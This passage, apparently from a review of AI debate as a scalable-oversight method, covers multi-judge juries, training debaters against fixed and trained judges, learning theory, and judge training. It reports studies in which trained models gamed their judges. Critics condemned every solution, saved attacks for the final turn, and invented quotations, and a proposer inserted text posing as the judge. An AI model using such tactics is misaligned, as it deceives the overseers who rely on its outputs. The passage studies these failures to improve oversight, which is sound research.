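Even the best of these judges was wrong four times out of five after the debate. It is unclear how closely this resembles human stubbornness. The model's instructions were to respond from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the instruction to keep its assigned perspective.

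Rahman and colleagues got a more promising result with a similar method. Their AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly the assigned belief overrides what the model already knows.

Carro and colleagues suggest that people gained more than models because debate may help most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The people had probably never heard most of the facts in these debates, while the larger models had probably been trained on them. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results, in which debate was most useful when the judge lacked the article. But the explanation is tentative, because people and models differ in many other ways and Carro and colleagues didn't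 directly vary the gap between judge and debater.

### Would a jury do better?

Combining several judges is an obvious remedy for individual mistakes. How well it works depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p, each judge's chance of being right, is 60%, a jury of three is right 64.8% of the time and a jury of seven 71.0%. But if a common false belief lowers p to 40% on some question, the jury of three is right only 35.2% of the time and the jury of seven 29.0%. Adding judges reduces the effect of random errors, but it also makes the jury more likely to be wrong when most judges would make the same mistake.

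*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the same distinction for debate in general. A protocol can average out random errors by collecting more human judgments, but it must be safe despite systematic errors.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a dishonest debater can make this problem worse by steering towards questions that judges get wrong. Carro and colleagues write that diverse juries might reduce the risk because their members are less likely to share the same errors. Adding jurors would not help if they all had the same biases.

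Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury, first by combining the verdicts of people who had read the debates. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of this improvement seems to come from reading the debate, since individuals were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. Compared with individuals, majority voting added about 1 point and confidence weighting about 4.

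Letting people talk to one another did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

The juries of language models had either three or seven members. In half of them, the researchers assigned the false belief to a bare majority of the members. If every judge had stuck to its assigned belief, voting would have been right exactly half the time. Juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies were right 53.8% of the time with three members and 56.3% with seven, which wasn't a significant difference.

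In some of these juries, three copies had to reach a consensus, and discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from juries that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When no consensus was required, judges who alone had the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone were wrong adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues consider this a possible challenge to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The challenge is indirect, because these judges were trying to agree and were not rewarded for exposing errors. They may also have held the false belief more strongly than the true one.

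Juries of different models did better in discussion. With seven members, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of juries with seven copies of the same model fell slightly. The diverse juries also had varied demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse juries.

Models from different developers may still make similar errors. *SLMJury* (2026) compared how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. A jury with more varied errors might do better, but a developer would have to know which questions each judge gets wrong to assemble one.

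In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debaters also had to argue for statements the researchers had written, so they could not search for a falsehood that most of a jury would believe. That search is a much harder test of a jury, and training debaters to win would encourage it.

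## What happens when debaters are trained against a fixed judge?

Most of the language models in these experiments had never practised debate, although Irving and colleagues meant it as a form of training. If lying really is harder than refuting a lie, they hoped that three more things would be true:

1. In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
2. Self-play can find something close to such an equilibrium, and training stays there once it arrives.
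3. At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

They also described how the second hope could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and, along the way, to point out flaws. Once there are no lies left to expose, they lose the ability to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

A small invented game shows how this could happen. A speaker can lie or be honest, and its opponent can check for lies or not. Each number is the speaker's payoff, and the opponent's payoff is the negative of that number.

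| | Opponent checks | Opponent doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker lies | −1 | +1 |
| Speaker is honest | +0.2 | 0 |

The 0.2 reflects the part of its turn that an opponent wastes when it looks for a lie and finds none. If the opponent always checks, the speaker does better by being honest. Once the speaker is honest, the opponent does better by not checking, and then the speaker does better by lying again. In the only equilibrium, the speaker lies one time in 11 and the opponent checks five times in 11. Two debaters that keep adjusting to each other's recent behavior can circle around this point without settling on it. If the 0.2 were zero, an honest speaker and an opponent that keeps checking would be in equilibrium, but the opponent would still gain nothing by checking.

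One possible remedy is to keep a pool of older versions as opponents, as the first AlphaGo program did in 2016. Later AlphaGo programs worked without one. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge, so they relied on its record in games such as Go and chess.

### Two early training runs

The AI Safety Camp team that rebuilt the digit game also used it to train a network. The network saw a whole image and guessed the digit. A search program then defended that guess in a debate before a judge that saw six pixels. If the guess won, the team adjusted the network to make that guess more likely. The network never saw a correct label, although the judge had learned from labelled images.

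Training was stable, and the network became significantly more accurate than the debates that trained it. The team thought some of the judge's errors cancelled out. Suppose the network is shown many 5s, and a guess of 5 wins 60% of its debates while a guess of 8 wins 30%. If the network makes both guesses equally often, training reinforces 5 twice as often as 8, and the imbalance grows as the network guesses 5 more often. It can end up guessing 5 almost every time, even though the judge still rejects that guess in 40% of debates.

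The debaters used only 100 rollouts per move, so they played about as well as debaters moving at random. The experiment therefore barely tests what happens when skilled debaters look for the judge's mistakes, though it does show that noisy verdicts can train an accurate network.

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had already adjusted to match human verdicts, and they kept it fixed while the debaters trained.

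At each of its turns in a practice debate, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. The reward r for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end. Training then aimed to make the model prefer speech y₀ to speech y₁ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r(y₀) − r(y₁))))

If the judge's confidence is 70% after one speech and 50% after the other, the target preference is 80%. A larger difference in confidence gives a stronger preference.

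After training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions. This gain was small but statistically significant, and another researcher had not found it in an earlier attempt. Training consultants in a similar way produced no similar gain.

By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant. The versions of the debater that did best with the training judge also tended to do best with GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they may have learned what worked on one particular judge.

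Refutation seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. One-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, led to equally accurate verdicts. The researchers also assigned the answer each debater defended, so the model practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones.

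### Better answers and worse verdicts

A project that reported its first results in July 2026 let the model choose its own answers. The task was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, from which the team kept the harder ones. The debaters were copies of the open model Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The team compared four kinds of training:

- **True labels:** the proposer earns a reward if its answer is correct.
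- **Consultancy:** the judge reads the proposer's solution and decides the reward.
- **Short debate:** a critic attacks the solution before the judge decides.
- **Long debate:** the proposer replies to the critic, and the critic then speaks again.

Answer accuracy on new questions rose in all four. With the weaker judge, both debates did better than consultancy and worse than true labels, as the team expected. But in the long debate, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake.

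The way the team calculated rewards helps to explain how answers could improve while verdicts got worse. For each question, the model produced eight debates, and each solution got credit for how far its reward was above the average of the eight. Let a be the chance that a correct solution wins, b the chance that a wrong one wins, and p the share of solutions that are correct. The average credit is roughly

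- for a correct solution: (1 − p)(a − b)
- for a wrong solution: −p(a − b)

The average push towards correct solutions depends only on the gap between a and b. If the critic lowers a from 90% to 30% and b from 70% to 10%, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but the push is as strong as before because the gap is still 20 percentage points. Learning stops if the attacks become so effective that the judge rejects correct and incorrect solutions equally often.

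The team blames its rules, which reward the critic whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, and let the critic speak last. In the long debate, the critic learned to appear to agree at first and save its attack for the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

The team suggests penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Irving and colleagues had proposed simultaneous statements in 2018 to remedy an unfair speaking order. They also suggested holding each debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, but that isn't possible when one side's job is to criticise what the other has written.

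The accuracy gains are preliminary. The published comparison used a single random seed and did not include an untrained critic, and the team had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, it could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the four kinds of training gave similar results. Even this judge gradually rejected more correct solutions.

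### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a stronger test in August 2026. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the frozen judge. They used harder competition problems, which left the model a lot of room to improve. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

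In the basic version, the proposer writes a solution, the critic responds, and the judge gives eight independent verdicts. The proposer earns the fraction of verdicts that accept the solution, and the critic earns the remainder, so six acceptances would give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge sees the solution without a critique.

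The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure what was happening. They define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. Let TP and FN be the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and TN and FP the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

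An invented example with 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions shows why this is useful. The average reward here is the share of solutions that the judge accepts.

| Stage of training | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 9 | 0.69 | 81% | 0.55 |
| Late | 68 | 27 | 0.95 | 71% | 0.15 |

The model's answers are exactly as accurate as before, even though its reward has risen a great deal. The judge can now hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

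Similarly, in the baseline, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and answer accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training | Peak answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true labels:

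(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

How accuracy changed after the peak matters more than the 2-point gain. A method that stays near its peak is much safer to use, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training the baseline at the right moment.

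Debate also trained more slowly than the baseline, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. To keep training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show the effect of a lower learning rate alone. Slower training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, whereas a slower baseline should eventually have started to decline.

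In the baseline, the proposer learned to insert text that posed as the judge or another participant. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained with a critic didn't develop the same habits, but they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

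Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. Preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer.

That last result seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, where optimising the critic added almost nothing. The results may differ because a proposer in training can learn a trick that works on every question, and only a critic that is also learning can adapt to it.

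These tricks seem to carry over easily between questions. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on true labels did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. The gap in reward was much smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have the same weaknesses on most questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. A few questions where the judge is easy to fool might therefore be enough to teach a model to fool it everywhere.

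### Did the debaters go round in circles?

In self-play, the win rate can stay steady while both sides change their strategies at the same pace. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics beat the same proposer more often until about 25%. After that, neither side clearly improved, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

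This result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. The test matched versions only about 5% of training apart, so a critic that had forgotten how to answer the crude lies of early training would not have faced them again.

The rules also make this kind of forgetting less likely. In the 2018 proposal, two honest debaters might both stop looking for lies, but a critic that is rewarded for every rejection always has a reason to attack. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and training produced the same behaviour when its instructions were to make the strongest case against every solution.

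Rewards also overrode the proposer's instructions. In one experiment, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, but after training it solved problems about as accurately as usual, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

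### The critic needs a word limit

The main results depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that answer accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but answer accuracy stayed stable.

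The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the debaters. The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle mistake, and a suitable limit may be hard to choose for other tasks. In this experiment, the researchers could use the true answers to see that accuracy had collapsed, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answers.

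The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it replies, while the proposer must write something that survives any attack. An extra turn for rebuttal can let the proposer answer. With the usual judge, a rebuttal made no difference because the judge's performance was already stable. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. For this judge, debate with a rebuttal worked best, followed by debate without one and then the baseline. The rebuttal raised answer accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the usual judge.

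The long debates in the July project also included a rebuttal, but the critic spoke again after it and learned to exploit this final turn. Speaking last may matter more than the number of turns, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two projects used different models and problems.

With the weakened judge, the rebuttal improved verdicts even though both sides argued badly. The critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations, and the proposer answered with emphatic and accusatory language. Kenton and colleagues regard the better verdicts as a tentative success, but say the debaters' behaviour isn't what they had hoped for.

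A truthful critic also has trouble persuading the judge. In another experiment, the researchers froze the solutions and trained only the critic, using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or it may have changed its initial judgment too rarely.

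### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Critics in both 2026 projects learned to mislead the judge, but the researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They want the critic to argue as hard as possible whatever the facts, as a lawyer would. In their view, the debate is working correctly if the first answers are correct and honest, even if the critic lies.

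The July team sees a critic that attacks correct solutions as an important flaw in the rules. It accepts that someone who cares only about the answers might tolerate a misled judge, but thinks the judge hacking may be its most important finding.

Good evidence supports the first view. Only the gap between the win rates of correct and wrong solutions affects what the proposer learns, and a lying critic can leave that gap intact. In one experiment with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead it. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge accepted many of them as real, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. A false objection also does less direct harm than a false answer, because it leads the judge to reject good work rather than accept bad work.

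But the critic's lies are harmless only while the gap lasts. The experiments without a word limit show that a critic can go too far, and a developer would have trouble noticing this on questions without known answers. Verdicts also matter directly if someone holds full debates after training to catch bad behaviour, a use that Kenton and colleagues mention.

The proposer and the critic are also the same model. Kenton and colleagues hope debate will prevent a broader problem, in which a model rewarded for cheating on some tasks starts to cheat in general. Rewarding the critic for misleading a judge might have the same effect, and the developer would then deploy a model that had practised deception. Using separate models for the two roles might prevent this, but would need twice as much memory. Neither project tested whether what the model learns as the critic affects its behaviour outside debates,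 so we can't yet assume that the critic's lies are harmless.

### What learning theory adds

The theorems about perfect play assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. In training, they have to learn this from the verdicts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied whether debaters can reach an equilibrium when there are far too many possible statements to try. They use the idea of regret. After T debates, a debater's regret is

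reward from the best single statement, used every time − reward actually received

If the average regret per debate shrinks towards zero for both sides of a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

Suppose a debater can choose among N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ statements, and has a tool that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. If it always uses the exact best reply, its regret can be as large as about √N, or 10¹⁵⁰. If it adds random noise before choosing, regret grows only in proportion to

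√(T ln N)

Ignoring constants, 70,000 debates would reduce average regret to about 0.1. A debater that always gives the exact best reply is predictable, so adding noise to its replies makes it harder to exploit.

This supports the hope that self-play can find equilibria, but important gaps remain. The theory assumes a tool that finds the best reply, which is probably the hardest part for a language model. The guarantee also covers only the average over all debates. In the lying-and-checking game, a speaker could lie in long bursts and still match the equilibrium on average, but a developer would deploy the last version, which could come from one of those bursts. The result also doesn't show that the equilibrium answer is correct.

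Chen and colleagues also added noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 questions, without training the models. The noisiest of three versions led to more correct verdicts than debates without noise, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045, one-tailed test).

Gradient training may not find the equilibrium that a theorem describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator assigns probabilities and the prover looks for mistakes in them. The models learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method, not merely a lack of scale.

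The evidence for this seems weak. Both players started from a model with only 1 billion parameters, which had to break down questions about passages several thousand words long. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability. The same method might fail with larger models too, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it failed because the game and the training were badly matched or because the players were too weak.

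*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who have to learn how the judge decides. In each round, a proposer answers a new question and debates a responder, and both then see the verdict. They know a set of ways the judge might decide, but not which one the judge uses. The debaters never see the true answer, and the paper counts how often the proposer gets it wrong.

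Let L_P and L_R be the numbers of debates that the proposer and the responder lose. Let U be the number in which the proposer gives the right answer and argues so well that no reply could win. One side loses each of the T debates, and the proposer is never wrong in the U unbeatable ones, so

wrong answers ≤ T − U = L_P + (L_R − U)

The term in brackets is the responder's regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. If both sides keep their regret low, the proposer makes few mistakes. Minimising worst-case losses doesn't guarantee this. A strong enough proposer could win every debate, so all the responder's strategies are equally good by that standard, including one that lets wrong answers through. In one example, the proposer then has a one in four chance of settling permanently on a wrong answer. With regret as the goal, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

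Lechner and colleagues also show that opposing debaters can fail where cooperating ones succeed. In their example, one question has an unknown answer that the verdict always reveals, whatever the debaters say. On every other question, the correct answer is the same, but the proposer can defend it against a determined responder only by guessing a hidden bit. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters that minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time.

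The hidden bits make it impossible to guarantee losing fewer than half the debates, so a proposer could keep guessing at random on the easy question and still meet the best possible guarantee. A sensible proposer would learn the answer after one verdict, so the example shows more about the weakness of the guarantee than about opposition preventing learning. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of finding the truth, which is what debate training is supposed to produce.

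More worryingly, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more wrong answers from the learner. Let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. With d = 10, 100 wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 1,000 wrong answers. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each answer, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. Lechner and colleagues prove the k × d result for debaters that cooperate, so neither side is trying to cause the judge's errors.

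## Does training the judge help?

A frozen judge keeps making the same mistakes, such as treating a liar's chosen pixels as random, and debaters can learn to exploit those mistakes. But a judge can learn from its mistakes only if someone supplies the true answers, which is why Irving and colleagues kept their judge frozen in 2018.

Researchers still disagree about which problem is worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents it. Even so, they added a critic instead of updating the judge. They think a critic has a better chance of working as models improve, because it uses the stronger model's abilities to help the judge. The August 2026 image study recommends training the judge in experiments. It argues that otherwise nobody can tell whether debate works for the reasons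 the theory gives or only compensates for an untrained judge's flaws.

### Practice on questions with known answers

One compromise is to train the judge on questions that people can already answer, then use it on questions they can't. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, reports an early attempt at the first step. The judge and debaters started as versions of Anthropic's Claude 2, and the questions were about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The debaters' reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred one answer to the other, and the judge learned to predict the correct answer.

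Radhakrishnan trained the models on 1,586 questions and tested them on 500 others. For comparison, Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions, showing it only each question and its two answers.

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge didn't improve, so the other judge had probably become better at evaluating arguments, not just at guessing answers. Each of the other judge's figures combines debates between debaters from different stages of training, so the gain is less likely to have come from better arguments alone. The size of the gain is uncertain because, with 500 questions, the margin of error on each figure is almost 4 percentage points.

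Training also made the judge less sensitive to differences in the debaters' skill, although a mismatch still reduced its accuracy considerably. Accuracy showed no clear trend when both debaters became stronger. The experiment had no consultancy version, so it doesn't show whether having an opponent helped.

The update proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would train the judge and debaters on many tasks with known answers, freeze the judge, and then train only the debaters on a new task. If the judge became reliable on the new task, it would have learned something general about evaluating arguments. Developers could then train the judge on questions with known answers and use it on the questions that matter without needing to know the answers.

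The provers a judge trains with also affect how easily it is deceived. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), a prover tries to convince a verifier, which plays the role of the judge. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, while those trained with provers that argued for an answer regardless of its truth learned to check what they were told.

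A judge trained on one model's arguments may misread those of the debater it later has to judge. The debater may also argue differently about videos it was trained on than about new ones. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), a study of scam videos, tried to avoid both problems by splitting the training videos in half, training a debater on each half, and having it argue about the other half. The judge learned from these debates and from arguments by the original model.

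### A judge that learns after every game

The August 2026 image study, in which the judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, went further by training the judge against players that adapted to it immediately. The training repeated four steps:

1. The players look for their best moves against the current judge, using 1,296 evaluations by the judge per image.
2. They reveal the cells they have chosen.
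3. The judge gives a probability to each of the ten classes.
4. The judge takes one gradient step, a small adjustment that makes the true class more likely the next time it sees such evidence.

If θ stands for the judge's adjustable parameters, training tries to minimise the average over all images of

−log J_θ(y | e_θ(x))

Here e_θ(x) is the evidence the players choose for image x, y is the true class, and J_θ is the probability the judge assigns to y. The parameters θ appear twice because they affect both which evidence the players show and how the judge interprets it.

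The researchers expect no cycles because only the judge is learning. The players have no parameters and search for their best moves again after each adjustment to the judge. They choose from a finite list, so a very small change in the judge usually leaves their choice the same. Each step is therefore ordinary gradient descent on a single quantity almost everywhere. Training should not move a judge away from the best policy its size allows. The researchers also had no trouble with stability in practice.

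This argument doesn't cover the points where a small adjustment to the judge makes the players switch to different evidence. The judge's loss can jump there, so in principle the judge could go back and forth between two kinds of mistake. Language-model debaters also have to learn their strategies gradually, so there would again be two learners, and each might keep adapting to the other without settling. The stable training is therefore weak evidence that training a judge together with language models would also be stable.

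### Three rules for the critic

A critic that only attacks never has to defend an answer of its own, so it can make the judge doubt correct claims. The researchers compared three scoring rules to see whether a different reward would help. J(p) is the judge's final probability for the proposer's class, and J(c) is its final probability for the critic's class.

| Rule | When the critic names a class | Proposer's payoff |
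|---|---|---|
| No rival | Never | J(p) |
| Early rival | Before the players have revealed all the cells | J(p) − J(c) |
| Late rival | After the players have revealed all the cells | J(p) − J(c) |

The critic tries to make the proposer's payoff as low as possible. It may name the same class as the proposer.

The researchers also varied what the judge saw. In some versions it saw only the cells, as in 2018, and in others it also saw the classes the players had named. The next table shows judge accuracy on digits, with the players revealing cells either in pairs or one at a time.

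| Protocol | Claims hidden, pairs | Claims hidden, one at a time | Claims visible, pairs | Claims visible, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, no rival | 92.3% | 85.2% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Debate, early rival | 58.4% | 58.6% | 94.0% | 88.3% |
| Debate, late rival | 87.8% | 81.4% | 94.1% | 88.8% |

In consultancy, judge accuracy was 95.8% with the claim hidden and 94.4% with it visible. No version of debate did better on digits.

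The early-rival rule failed with hidden claims because the players often named the same class. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the judge would give 50% to the 4 and 30% to the 9. If the critic names the 9, the proposer's payoff is 0.2. If the critic also names the 4, the proposer's payoff falls to 0, which is better for the critic. When both players name the same class, the payoff is 0 whatever the judge sees, so neither has a reason to reveal useful cells. The judge's accuracy was about 58%, close to the 60.6% of a judge that sees random cells. When players revealed pairs, the proposer's own answers were still right 93.8% of the time.

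The late-rival rule avoids this problem. The critic can wait until the end and name whichever class the judge favours, so the proposer gets 0 if that class is its own and less than 0 otherwise. The proposer therefore has a reason to show good evidence, while the critic tries to make the judge favour another class.

Another solution would be to make the players name different classes. That is easy with ten digits, but the researchers don't think it would work for open-ended questions, where nobody has a reliable way to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

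Debates in which players alternated single cells were less accurate in almost every case than debates that used pairs, and the researchers found no clear explanation. The difference may be partly because players considered only six randomly chosen cells at each turn, compared with 36 pairs in the other version.

### Why the judge learned to believe the proposer

When the judge could see the proposer's claim, its accuracy was almost equal to the proposer's answer accuracy in every version. The judge had learned mostly to adopt the claim. This resembles the credulous judge in consultancy, but it worked fairly well because the judge's acceptance of the claim depended slightly on the evidence.

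Suppose again that the image shows a 4. With its best evidence, the proposer can make the judge 96% sure of the true claim that the digit is a 4, but only 90% sure of the false claim that it is a 9. The judge would believe either claim, but the proposer does better by telling the truth. If the judge were 96% sure of every claim, the proposer would do equally well naming any digit.

Training on the true class creates this difference. Whenever the judge believes a false claim that the cells could have exposed, its loss goes up, and the next adjustment makes that claim less convincing. But the judge sees only four cells and has a small network, so it can't catch every lie. Some false claims remain more convincing than the truth, and the proposer makes them. On the whitened clothing images, consultancy and debate in pairs each produced wrong answers about a quarter of the time, while a classifier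 that saw the whole image was wrong 3.0% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the judge used the adversarial structure of the debate. They trained comparison judges on the same kind of evidence but shuffled the labels showing which player had revealed each cell. With hidden claims and no rival, this lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in pairs, and from 85.2% to 73.7% with single cells. The judge may have used the missing information only to work out what the proposer was claiming. With visible claims, shuffling made little difference.

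In another version, the judge had the apparently simpler task of saying whether the proposer's claim was correct. Answer accuracy collapsed even though the judges' training loss fell steadily. For ten of the 13 judges, accuracy ended between 9.8% and 10.3%, the level of random guessing, and the best reached only 20.4%.

The researchers conclude that a judge should train on exactly what the debate is supposed to produce, in this case the correct class. The other target, whether the proposer's claim is true, may have failed because a judge can do well on it without giving the proposer any reason to find the right answer. If the proposer names digits at random, a judge that rejects every claim is right 90% of the time. A judge that has to name the digit gains much less from knowing that a claim is false, because nine other digits are still possible.

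This could be a problem for training language-model judges, which often decide only whether a solution is correct. Open-ended questions have no short list of answers to choose from. The researchers suggest asking the judge how likely each debater's answer is to be correct and rewarding it for accurate probabilities, but they haven't tested this.

### What remains for the opponent to do?

Training the judge removed most of debate's advantage over consultancy. On whitened clothing, consultancy's answer accuracy rose from 50.6% with the frozen judge to 75.5% with a trained judge that could see the claim, while debate in pairs rose only from 73.3% to between 75.4% and 76.2%. The trained judges also had a different design, and the players facing them searched only a small sample of the possible evidence, so training may not explain the whole change. Still, consultancy's much larger gain fits the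 researchers' view that the critic had mainly been protecting an easily fooled judge.

Training did make carefully chosen evidence more useful. In a follow-up on whitened images of clothing, a trained judge in consultancy was right 76.6% of the time, while averaging a similar judge's opinion over every possible set of cells gave 64.6% accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the gain over averaging was less than one percentage point.

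The complexity results in the 2018 paper suggest that debate should have an advantage even if the judge's only weakness is limited computing power. The researchers argue that if debate beats consultancy only when the judge is untrained, it works for the wrong reason. Their experiment is a limited test of this, though, because the judges were small networks looking at simple images. The researchers think that larger judges with more complex images might use the debate better.

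The game also contained no arguments. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out for itself what either side might say about the four cells, but a weaker judge might benefit from having the debaters do this. The researchers tried adding a very simple form of argument by letting the players attach a symbol, 0 or 1, to each cell. The symbols had no fixed meaning. The players mostly used them to repeat the proposer's claim, which the judge could already see, and accuracy hardly changed.

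The text experiments by Arnesen and colleagues were more encouraging, because debate kept its advantage with a judge trained to be less credulous. But that judge didn't keep learning from the debates, so it may have had flaws that further training would have removed.

Even if debate's advantage over consultancy disappears with a fully trained judge, the opponent could still be useful. A developer with enough true answers to train the judge fully on a task could usually train the model on them directly. Debate is for tasks where that isn't possible and the judge probably still has flaws, so an opponent that makes those flaws harder to exploit is valuable. But if the advantage does disappear, there is less reason to expect debate to let a judge supervise much harder problems than consultancy can.

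### Training a human judge

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that people might become better judges through teaching or practice. Human judges could not directly copy the image study's method, in which the digit judges made ten passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images and faced newly chosen evidence each time. People can learn from far fewer examples, but they would still need a skilled opponent that kept adapting to them and someone who knew the right answers.

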